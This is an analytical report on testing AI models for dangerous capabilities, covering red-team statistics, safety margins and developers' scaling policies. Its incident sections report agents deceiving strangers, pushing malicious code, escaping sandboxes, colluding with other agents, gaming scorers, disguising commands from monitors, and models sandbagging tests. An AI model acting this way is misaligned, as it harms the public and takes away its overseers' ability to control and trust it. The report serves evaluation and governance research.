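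*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an earlier edition of the international statement on research priorities, describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code. Testers missed this because they hadn't tried such inputs, and it was discovered only after the system's release. An attacker could use the same trick deliberately.

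Rare triggers are very hard to rule out by trying many ordinary prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two models, one of which gives harmful answers half as often as the other. If the worse model's rate is 1%, then 520 prompts without a harmful answer cut the odds that testers have that model to about a fourteenth of what they were. If its rate is 0.1%, the same result cuts the odds by less than a quarter. If its rate is one in 100,000, testers would need about 139,000 prompts without a harmful answer to halve the odds.

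These figures depend on the prompts being independent and resembling the inputs the model will receive in use. Testers can do better by looking for inputs that are likely to cause trouble, but they still have to guess where to look. Barnett and Thiergart are most sceptical about tests of models that act on their own, because these models might use abilities that no human tester had drawn out.

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that a safety case based only on a model's behaviour has to assume that the model is cooperating. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained some models to underperform on certain tests and had a second team try to identify them. Prompting didn't reliably restore the models' performance, but fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored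 it fully in every underperforming model. Training on examples from other tests didn't work, so testers need a correct example of the same task, which they won't have if no human can do it. The researchers had built in the underperformance, so a model that held back for reasons of its own might respond differently.

### What published studies leave out

Readers can't judge how much a failure proves if a study doesn't describe its set-up. *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers first posted by Gringras and Salahshoor in May 2026, found that most descriptions were incomplete. They could examine the full text of about a quarter of the papers. Only 18.4% of these gave the date of the test, and only 5.6% of those on models able to use tools disclosed whether the model had access to them. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) reported every setting that applied.

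Many papers also tested outdated models. Gringras and Salahshoor compared each paper's strongest model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using an Epoch AI index that combines many test results into one score. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. Among papers published in the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

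The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. When a paper gave no test date, the researchers usually assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may have been more careful in other ways, so their gap isn't necessarily typical either.

Despite these omissions, an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. A doctor or official who reads that "AI" failed at a task may not realise that the experiment used an old model without tools.

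The audit found no significant difference between papers with negative and positive conclusions in how strong the tested models were. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments, so they can't say how often a current model with good tools would have succeeded. Most papers in their sample are about ordinary uses such as medicine, rather than dangerous capabilities. The audit therefore gives readers a reason to discount broad claims about what AI can't do, but it doesn't show that those claims are false.

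### When a failure is strong evidence

Kaur's analysis can also be used to defend failed tests, because it shows that a failure can be very informative if a dangerous model would probably have succeeded. After *n* independent failures,

new odds = old odds × ((1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀))ⁿ

The odds here are the odds that the model has the dangerous ability. *q*₁ is the chance that one round of testing would succeed if the model had the ability, and *q*₀ is the chance of an apparent success if it didn't. On a task that nobody can complete by luck, *q*₀ is close to zero.

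The table gives the chance that the model has the ability after one or three independent teams have failed to bring it out, starting from a 50% chance before any tests.

| Chance that each team would bring out the ability | After one team fails | After three teams fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% |
| 10% | 47% | 42% |

If three teams fail to get a model to show an ability, their failures can come close to ruling it out when the teams are skilled, but are weak evidence when they are not. Similarly, failing a very difficult test says little about whether a model is dangerous if even a dangerous model would usually fail it.

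Nobody knows *q*₁ exactly, but testers can estimate it roughly by trying their methods on a model with a known hidden ability. METR suggests using a model trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the testers can't recover the ability without the password, their failure to find an ability in another model is weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

The calculation also depends on the teams being independent. Three teams that use the same scaffold could all miss an ability that a different scaffold would reveal, so their combined results may be little more informative than one team's. A model that recognised every test and underperformed on purpose would also mislead all three teams in the same way.

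A failed test is more convincing when the agent falls far short. If an agent with good tools can't do even the easier parts of an attack, an attacker would have to fix many weaknesses at once. But an agent that completes all but one step may need only one new tool. The score alone doesn't show how large the shortfall is. GPT-4 Turbo's 5%, for example, turned out to reflect its scaffold. Testers should measure the shortfall after serious elicitation, and look at which steps failed as well as how many.

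A longer attempt is less likely to have worked if the agent's success rate levelled off well before it ran out of tokens, provided that no other limit caused the plateau. But the plateau is weak evidence about how the agent would do with a new tool.

Evidence that a model lacks an ability is strongest when several teams using different methods all find a large shortfall and a flat curve, and when fine-tuning on good examples hasn't closed the gap. Even then, Barnett and Thiergart are right that the results don't prove the ability is absent. But such evidence could justify a decision about ordinary attackers over the next few months, which doesn't require showing that nobody will ever get the model to succeed.

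## Testing agents with real tools

An agent's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers gave it tools at least as good as a likely attacker's, and attackers have the internet. But an agent with internet access can also reach people outside the test. In July 2026, during hacking tests at the AI Security Institute (AISI), agents tried to deceive members of the public and slip malicious code into a real software project. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that tests could do harm. Testers can prevent most of this harm by cutting the agent off from the outside world, but they then learn less about what a real user could do with it.

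### Closed and live environments

When a model under test calls a tool, the testers' software carries out the action in a sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a sandbox as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI. In a closed test, the agent can reach only the machines and files the testers put in the sandbox, while in a live test it can also reach outside services, up to the whole internet. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that technology companies have isolated their sandboxes for a generation so that the software they are testing can't damage anyone else's systems.

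A closed test can understate a model's ability by withholding something any user would have, such as internet access. In one of Cheng and colleagues' chemistry tasks, the model got past an obstacle by installing a program. Offline, it would have had to write the program itself or give up, and the testers might have attributed a failure to weak chemistry skills.

Tests on a simulated network can also overstate an agent's ability if nobody is defending the network. A real company may have staff who notice an intruder and disconnect the machines the intruder is using. An alarm does little to stop an attacker unless a person or program acts on it. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticised standard hacking challenges for representing this kind of monitoring poorly, and described AISI's work on simulated networks that include defensive software. Yet the network on which Mythos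 Preview completed its 32-step attack a year later had no active defenders.

Missing tools mainly weaken the evidence from a failure, while missing defenders weaken the evidence from a success:

| Test | What a success shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, no defenders | The agent can carry out the attack when nobody responds | The tools inside weren't enough, but a user with more tools might succeed |
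| Closed, with defenders | The agent can beat these defences even without outside tools | Either the defences worked or the agent lacked a tool, and the transcript may show which |
| Live tools, no defenders | The agent can carry out the attack with tools a user could also get, when nobody responds | The agent probably can't do it with the tools now available, if the testers tried hard enough |

The two errors may partly cancel out, but nobody can count on that. Suppose an agent breaks into 40% of the networks in a closed test, and would break into 70% with tools from the internet. If real defenders stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, its success rate against real companies would be 35%, and the closed test would have been close by luck. If they stopped one in ten, the rate would be 63%, and if they stopped nine in ten, it would be 7%.

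Barnett and Thiergart make a similar point about successes. Testers can predict how a model will do on further tasks from the same set, but it isn't clear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. Making the simulated network larger doesn't solve this. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest network AISI has built, as Kovacs reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026). To judge what such a result means for a real company, readers need to know how well the network was defended and how many steps the attack took.

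### The incident at AISI

According to its August 2026 *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet because they needed to download tools and because it wanted to measure what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as trusted testers can, so the agents had internet access without those filters, a combination ordinary users don't get.

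The exercise compared a new simulated network with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond their task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. These figures don't give a reliable rate for either model, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

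That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the code's reviewer, who rejected it. The agent also tried to persuade other people to run harmful code. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases people's alertness, rather than any technical barrier, prevented it.

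The agents used the connection AISI had given them and did not break out of the sandbox. Nobody had told them what they were not allowed to do with the connection. Faulty instructions led some of them to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond it. This doesn't fully explain their behaviour, since some other agents did the same with correct instructions. AISI couldn't tell when the main agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it thought they were part of a fictional exercise.

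The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving its systems, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. Nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. AISI says it had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most of its testing:

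1. **Tighter internet controls.** Testers must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and AISI controls more precisely what the agents can reach.
2. **Live monitoring.** AISI watches each test as it runs, so that it can flag or block actions outside the task.
3. **Safer test design.** Testers assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, limit in advance how far it could go, and check that the intended solution works.

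AISI's two-month pause also had a drawback. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates for software, they would have grown by nearly half during the pause. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for about a month after finding that its own models had reached real systems during tests, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026).

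### Agents that work together

AISI had chosen to give its agents internet access. In OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face earlier the same month, agents gained access that nobody had meant them to have, partly by cooperating.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks and intended to keep them isolated from one another. But the agents shared a service for installing software, and some found they could use it to leave messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given an impossible task and were looking for a way to trick the program that scored them.

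Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. METR concluded that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. For some agents, a test designed to measure them individually had therefore become a test of a large group. The fraction of attempts that succeeded would measure neither one agent's ability nor the group's.

Cooperation also violates the assumption in Kaur's formula that agents fail independently, since a hundred agents may all fail by following the same mistaken advice from a message board.

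In both incidents, the agents had more tools than the testers had chosen. OpenAI's agents could use each other, and AISI's could use what other agents had left behind and any stranger they could deceive. A published score that lists "command line, internet access" would omit these additions. Testers can find them by reading the transcripts, but those may be unreliable too. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones, though only on a small scale. Testers therefore need a second record of what the agent did, kept where the agent can't change it.

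Agents often break the rules of a test. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. When an agent cheats to complete a task, its success is weak evidence of the skill the task was designed to measure, but it may be strong evidence of another, equally worrying skill.

### What safer tests cost in realism

Dan Lahav, who runs the testing company Irregular, told Bloomberg that testers have to get a model "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". In the interview, which Claims Journal republished, Lahav and others suggest that some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Irregular has a stake in this, since its own configuration mistakes had let models onto the internet during some tests. Lahav is right that sealing off a model can hide what it can do, but testers can copy most of an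 attacker's software into a closed environment. They can't copy the people, and they have no right to experiment on strangers, but they can hire defenders or recruit volunteers, as Kinniment and colleagues did for their phishing test.

Testers can give agents a collection of stored web pages instead of access to the internet. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced offline environments for training and testing its most advanced models. The company indexed and stored a large number of web pages, and the models can search and browse only those, as 程 explains in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (2026). Without any web tasks, training would not have covered the web work that models do later. Using stored pages makes a test slightly less realistic when the agent only has to look up established facts, but much less realistic when it needs to open an account or download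 a tool released last week, because the agent can't do anything that the testers didn't prepare for.

Simulated websites and people can fill part of that gap. They also let testers observe harmful behaviour safely. In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models. But agents may recognise a simulation and behave differently. When AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the people running it, despite AISI's first attempts to hide identifying clues.

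An offline environment isn't necessarily closed, either. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack its new defences, the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

Testers can keep some real tools available by limiting agents to a list of permitted sites. This would have suited AISI, which wanted agents to be able to download software, but the most serious actions took place on a site that people use both to get software and to talk to each other. Testers would need to allow downloads from such a site but block posting. They would also have to guess which sites an attacker would use, and if they left out an important one, they could mistake the agent's lack of access for a lack of skill.

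Telling the agent what is off limits is easy, but it isn't enough. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns testers against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises them to limit the agent's permissions, use passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

Live monitoring sacrifices the least realism because it leaves the agent's tools in place, but it has to work quickly. OpenAI aims to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, which is far better than three days, but an agent can still take many actions in that time. Monitors are often AI models that read another model's actions and written reasoning, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties this kind of monitoring depends on are weakening.

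Monitoring also makes scores harder to interpret. If 40 of 100 attempts succeed, 50 fail and a monitor stops the other 10, the success rate without the monitor would have been between 40% and 50%. Leaving out the stopped attempts gives 44%, but they may have been the most resourceful ones. Testers should report stopped attempts separately.

With staged access, testers begin in a closed environment and add recorded web pages, then downloads from a few real sites, and then wider access if the agent has kept to its task. This takes more runs and time, and good behaviour at one stage doesn't guarantee it at the next. But comparing the stages shows how much each kind of access adds to the score. Testers can also reserve live access for cases where it could change the conclusion. They don't need it if the agent has already completed a dangerous task offline.

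Any of these limits can make a new model look weaker than it is. Suppose an older model scored 60% with open internet access, and its successor scores 60% under stricter controls. If the older model scores only 45% when testers rerun it under those controls, the successor has improved by 15 points, which the original scores hid.

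## Safety margins and repeated testing

However realistic a test is, people may later use the model with better tools and larger budgets. A safety policy can allow for this by requiring stronger protections while a model is still some way below the level thought dangerous, and new tests before it could close that gap, which is called the safety margin. Going by the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) figures for hacking, a developer that tests every six months should start protections at about two-fifths of the dangerous level if its tests use a large token budget, but at about a seventeenth if they use a small one. The leading companies' early policies set fixed numbers for margins or retesting, but the companies have dropped most of them, partly because nobody could show that they were right.

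### How large a margin has to be

Suppose a developer measures a capability at level *M* and believes that a model becomes dangerous at level *D*. Before the next test, the capability that people can get out of the developer's models may grow by a factor *G*. The developer can safely wait for the next test only if

*M* × *G* < *D*

Protections should start when a test result reaches *D*/*G*, where *D* is the dangerous level of capability and *G* is the factor by which capability could grow between tests. If capability could grow fourfold between tests, protections should start at a quarter of the dangerous level.

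Three things contribute to *G*: newer models, better tools and scaffolds, and the gap between the token budget in the test and the budget users can afford. The budget gap already exists on the day of the test, so it isn't really growth, but it affects the calculation in the same way. Multiplying the three gives only an approximation, because improvements can overlap or reinforce one another.

*G* also has to cover the time it takes to respond. If a developer tests every six months, takes a month to run the tests and needs two more months to build safeguards, nine months can pass between one test and the safeguards built in response to the next.

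The calculation only works for measures that can meaningfully be multiplied, such as a time horizon. A success rate of 60% can't grow by a factor of 2.4, because that would put it above 100%. *D* is the least certain number, because no experiment has shown what length of task an agent must be able to complete before it is dangerous.

### A worked example

AISI estimated in February 2026 that time horizons for hacking were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months (2^(6/4.7)).

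A test with 2.5 million tokens needs a second factor. Raising the budget to 50 million, which users can afford, lengthened the estimated horizon of current frontier models from roughly two hours to 14, or about sevenfold. Together,

*G* ≈ 2.4 × 7 ≈ 17

Suppose a policy treats a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, as dangerous. The table shows when protections would have to start.

| Tokens allowed in the test | Growth to allow for | Result at which protections start |
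|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 17 times | 2.4 hours |
| 50 million | 2.4 times | 16.5 hours |

A model that scores two hours on the first test and 14 on the second passes both, and either result gives a forecast of about 34 hours by the next test. The second test measures the gain from a larger budget, while the forecast from the first relies on an assumed sevenfold gain. If a new model gained twelvefold, the first test would still give a forecast of 34 hours, when the right figure was 58. The second test would show a horizon of 24 hours, and protections would start.

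The example assumes that horizons grow equally fast at both budgets, but AISI's results suggest they don't. With 50 million tokens, the doubling time may be closer to three months, so horizons would grow fourfold in six months. The model with the 14-hour horizon would then reach 56 hours and should have failed. So 2.4 is probably too small a factor even for the larger test.

AISI's trend compares successive models, and one unchanged model wouldn't improve at that rate. The trend suits a company that keeps deploying new models between full tests. A company that releases one model and leaves it unchanged needs to allow only for gains from better tools, better scaffolds and larger budgets, but it has much less data for estimating those gains.

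Two further assumptions make the margin too small. The example assumes no new tools, although specialised attack programs like those of Singer and colleagues could add a great deal to a model's capability. It also assumes that nobody would use more than 50 million tokens, although an attempt of that size cost AISI only about $10. The absence of defenders in most tests has the opposite effect, because attacks are easier without them.

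### When the trend breaks

The required margin depends heavily on the growth rate. In the table, the dangerous level stays at 40 hours and the test has a realistic budget.

| Doubling time | Growth in three months | Growth in six months | Protections start at (six-month tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 23.8 hours |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 16.5 hours |
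| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 12.6 hours |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 10 hours |

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. A developer that relied on this estimate would have added no protections to a model with a 23-hour horizon. If the true doubling time was three months, the developer's models would have reached a 92-hour horizon by the next test, more than twice the dangerous level.

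A developer can allow for faster growth by choosing a larger margin, provided the growth is steady. A sudden jump is harder to allow for, because the developer has to estimate *G* from the past. Suppose a model scores 14 hours, and a week later somebody connects a tool that triples its horizon. The model immediately passes the dangerous level, almost six months before the next test. Monthly tests would reveal the problem sooner but wouldn't prevent it.

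With a margin wide enough for every plausible jump in capability, a test would hardly distinguish one model from another. In the experiment by Singer and colleagues, specialised programs raised the number of networks a model could break into from three to 37, about twelvefold. The number of networks isn't a time horizon, but if a policy allowed for a twelvefold jump in time horizon as well as six months of growth, protections would start at a horizon of less than an hour and a half. Today's best models exceed that even with 2.5 million tokens. Some people would welcome that result, but the policy would then require protections for every leading model, whatever its test result.

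### What should trigger a new test

The simplest trigger for repeating a test is a set date. Anyone can check whether a developer kept to it, and it allows for every kind of improvement, including those nobody noticed. But the date may come months after the change that mattered. A trigger based on training computation prompts an early retest when a model is much larger but, like the measure that Shevlane and colleagues proposed, misses new tools.

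A third option is to test again whenever the tools, scaffold or token budget change. This deals with the problem directly, though it works best for changes the developer makes itself. A developer can test its model with a browser before adding one to its product, but it may never hear that a customer has written a better scaffold. Running every test again for every new tool would be very expensive. A cheaper first check is to rerun the tasks that the model nearly completed last time.

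Bova, Di Stefano and Han (December 2024) modelled this kind of monitoring mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They simulated a testing programme that tries to track how dangerous AI systems are becoming, and found that it can produce biased estimates of the danger or notice late that a system has crossed a threshold. They attribute both failures to uncertainty about how capabilities will develop and to competition between developers. The work is theoretical, so it illustrates how delays arise but does not measure how long they last in practice.

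If capability grows steadily, a test that underestimates it also raises the alarm late. A test that shows half of a model's true time horizon is late by one doubling, which is 4.7 months on AISI's February trend. A test that shows a seventh of it, as one with too few tokens might, is late by 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months. Testing every month instead of every six months shortens the longest wait for a test by five months, but it doesn't reduce the delay caused by underestimation. A developer with a limited testing budget should usually make sure its tests have enough tokens and the right tools before it runs them more often.

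### Anthropic's early numbers

Anthropic tried to apply fixed margins. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the original policy of September 2023 called for a full assessment every three months, 1% of computation for elicitation and a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level. Growth in "effective compute" also triggered an assessment. This measure combines training computation with improvements in method, so a fourfold increase means that a model performs as if it had been trained with four times the computation.

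If a developer retests after fourfold growth and keeps a sixfold buffer, a factor of 1.5 remains for any other improvements between tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated later that year that most of the post-training enhancements they studied improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training computation would. Even if their estimates were much too high, a factor of 1.5 left little room for three months of new prompts, tools and scaffolds.

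The company also had trouble following the rules. In a review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that its latest tests were three days late and that some lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one domain, staff hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer and relied on rough predictions instead. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

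The missing elicitation seems more serious than the missed deadline, since three days hardly matter at any of the growth rates above.

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and lengthened the interval to six months. It said that testing every three months had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness, and that the science wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept this approach and required a full assessment of a model after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months of fine-tuning and other enhancements. Anthropic counted the enhancements in calendar time because it could not measure their effect. The official in charge of the policy could also order an assessment at any time.

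That version covered tools more thoroughly than the schedule suggests. Testers had to use models without safety training and consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker could obtain. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. They then had to forecast informally how much the results would rise before the next round with further training and elicitation.

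Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Enhancements counted as "widely accessible" if they were available to a moderately resourced group without much custom infrastructure.

This put the burden of proof in the right place, since doubt led to more protection. But the rules made an exception for surprising advances, which is where a margin based on past trends fails. If a newly invented tool had suddenly made a model dangerous, the earlier assessment would not have broken the rules by failing to anticipate it.

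### Risk Reports instead of fixed tests

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times. On 2 December, the company still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as current. The policy's main instrument is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report describes what the models can do, what harm they might cause and which protections are in place, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

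Version 3.4 has no numerical margin and no trigger based on effective compute. Between regular reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also do so within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Both triggers concern new models. Connecting an existing model to a powerful new tool doesn't clearly set off either, so Anthropic might not analyse that change until the next regular report.

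Anthropic (2026) said it made the rewrite partly because the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a study ends.

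Anthropic's other reasons were about competition and politics. It thought that one company alone might be unable to provide some protections for later, more capable models, and that pausing while less careful competitors continued could make the world less safe. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

One clause in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research works like a safety margin. The company counts the threshold as met if it observes "or expects" progress at double the earlier rate, for reasons that plausibly include automation. This lets it act on a forecast before it measures the acceleration.

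*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged that in the past it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it. When a measurement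 is that close to the threshold, the answer depends on small choices in the calculation, and a rule that waited for the figure to pass 2 would have had no safety margin.

Acting on expectations avoids that delay, but outsiders can't easily check them. Anthropic withheld its forecasts for future models from METR's public assessment, and hasn't said which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

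### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* accepts that any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities probably gives a lower bound on what people will get from it. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account but does not quantify it. A 2023 draft had called for new tests at least every time effective compute doubled. The 2025 version relies more on judgement, and covers significant changes to how the company offers an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it.

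Google DeepMind comes closest to stating the condition a safety margin must meet. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* gives its early-warning tests an alert threshold, meant to flag that a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. Under the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

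The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with parts of the AI Act. It is the only one of these documents that lists both new tools and more computation at the time of use as reasons to update a risk assessment.

| Policy | Tools in testing | Margin | When to reassess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Those a realistic attacker could obtain | Room for expected gains, with no fixed number | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of enhancements |
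| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | No specific rule | None in numbers, though one threshold counts expected progress | Every three to six months, and for significantly more capable or riskier models |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Tools and scaffolds that the expected attacker could use | Judgement, treating results as a probable lower bound | New frontier models and significant changes in how it offers a model |
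| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Suitable scaffolds and other additions | An alert threshold below the critical level | Regularly, and more often if progress makes the buffer too small |
| EU code (July 2025) | Tools and scaffolds that match the expected use | Required, and must allow for later gains and weak elicitation | After material changes, including new tools, and usually every six months for the most capable models |

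As written, the European code is the best of these. It requires a margin, explains what the margin is for, and makes companies report to a public body, the EU's AI Office. But it lets companies choose the size of the margin, so one could choose 1.5 and another 15 while both followed the code faithfully. Companies also judge whether a change is material, and the code waives the six-monthly update in some cases, such as when the model hasn't changed.

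### Whether flexible policies can bind

Critics object that a company can always satisfy a policy that depends on its own judgement. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, writes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had originally committed to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewritten policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and made flexibility its basic principle.

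Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic commits to delaying development until it has a strong safety argument only in certain situations, such as when it clearly leads its competitors or when all of them already have strong safety arguments. Its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. Outside review is required only when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk, though the trust that oversees the company can ask for a review at any time.

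Anthropic's case against the old numbers is convincing but limited. Nobody could show that six was the right buffer, and in one domain Anthropic's tests weren't designed to measure it. A precise rule based on a guess can also do harm if staff spend their time running poor tests to meet a deadline.

But a company can leave the method of testing open and still promise to add protections whenever it can't show that a model is safely below a threshold, as Anthropic did in version 2.2. Uncertainty about the science is a reason to drop the sixfold buffer, but not the promise to pause. Anthropic's reason for dropping that promise is the argument about competitors, which may be right but doesn't depend on how well anyone can measure a model.

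Precise rules also let outsiders see when a company breaks them. Anthropic could admit to being three days late only because its old policy set an interval. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell if the company misjudged whether a model is "significantly more capable". The best compromise is probably to set precise rules for what is easy to check, such as dates, minimum token budgets and a duty to retest before launching a new tool, and to leave the size of the margin to a published forecast that outsiders can later compare with the results.

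A company with a flexible policy can still act cautiously. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause counts against the claim that the policy change left the company free to ignore risk, but it is voluntary, and the company can end it when it likes.

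In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive proposes legislation that would go further (Amodei, 2026). It would include required testing, evaluators inside companies and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A speed limit would slow the growth of *G*, so a given margin would last longer. The other measures in this section are meant to estimate *G* or shorten the time over which it grows.

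### When safety depends on a model's limits

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed another part of the same Risk Report, on whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had claimed. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, rather than that the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

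The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that there were no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

An argument that a model is too weak to do much harm gets less reliable with every improvement in capability, though good safeguards might still work on a more capable model. At METR's latest growth rate for software, time horizons will be about three times as long six months after the review. Nobody knows what horizon would make the argument fail, so the review supports a judgement about the models of July but provides very little evidence about those of the following January. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale as one of the limitations of its case.

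### Monitoring after release

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can also monitor how people use it. This partly makes up for a safety margin that is too small, because users try far more tools and scaffolds than testers can. If a new scaffold suddenly lets customers complete much longer hacking tasks, the developer can see this in its records even if it did not forecast the gain. It can then restrict access while it retests the model with a similar scaffold.

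For models that need stronger protections, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was within the accepted range, and to review that evidence regularly. The company also had to show that it could detect when someone got around its safeguards and fix the problem quickly enough to matter.

Monitoring works best against long projects. Suppose a monitor has a 10% chance of noticing each step of an attack and cuts off the user when it does. An attacker has only a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of getting through 30 steps unnoticed, but a 90% chance of getting an answer to a single dangerous question. In practice, the steps aren't independent, and an attacker can spread them over several accounts. Still, the long agent tasks that new tools make possible give a monitor the most chances to notice an attack.

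A monitor provides protection only while it is switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in Anthropic's filters for exchanges with contractors. Contractors are fewer than the public and better known to the company, so the gap may have caused little danger, but a safety argument that relied on those filters would have been wrong throughout that period.

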